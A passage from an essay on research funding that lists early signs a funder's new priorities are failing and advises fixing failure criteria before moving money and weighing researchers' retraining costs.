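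Most fields would wait many years for that many results, so they need earlier signs:

- The labels change but the work doesn't. Researchers may describe their old projects in terms of the new priorities. Comparing the content of their papers before and after a grant, as Myers did, can reveal this.
- Researchers return to their old subjects when the grants end. If most do so within five years, the field is paying for retraining again and again.
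- Few good people apply for the top targets, or those who do want much more money than expected. Moving costs may then exceed the gain from the better order.
- A second team that has not seen the original scores rates the chosen targets no higher than a random sample of the others.
- The targets in the reserved share do as well as the ranked ones. One or two surprises mean little, but if this continues over many targets, ρ is probably close to zero.
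- New assessments keep refining the scores without changing what the field funds. The field should then spend less on ranking and find out why nobody is using the results.

A funder should decide what would count as failure before moving the money, because people who have staked their careers on the new priorities will find reasons to keep going. If the priorities fail, researchers who have already retrained can't recover that time, so the funder should compare what they would achieve from now on in each area, allowing for the time and money a second move would take. Priorities that were not worth adopting may still be worth keeping for the researchers who have already moved, while new entrants go elsewhere.
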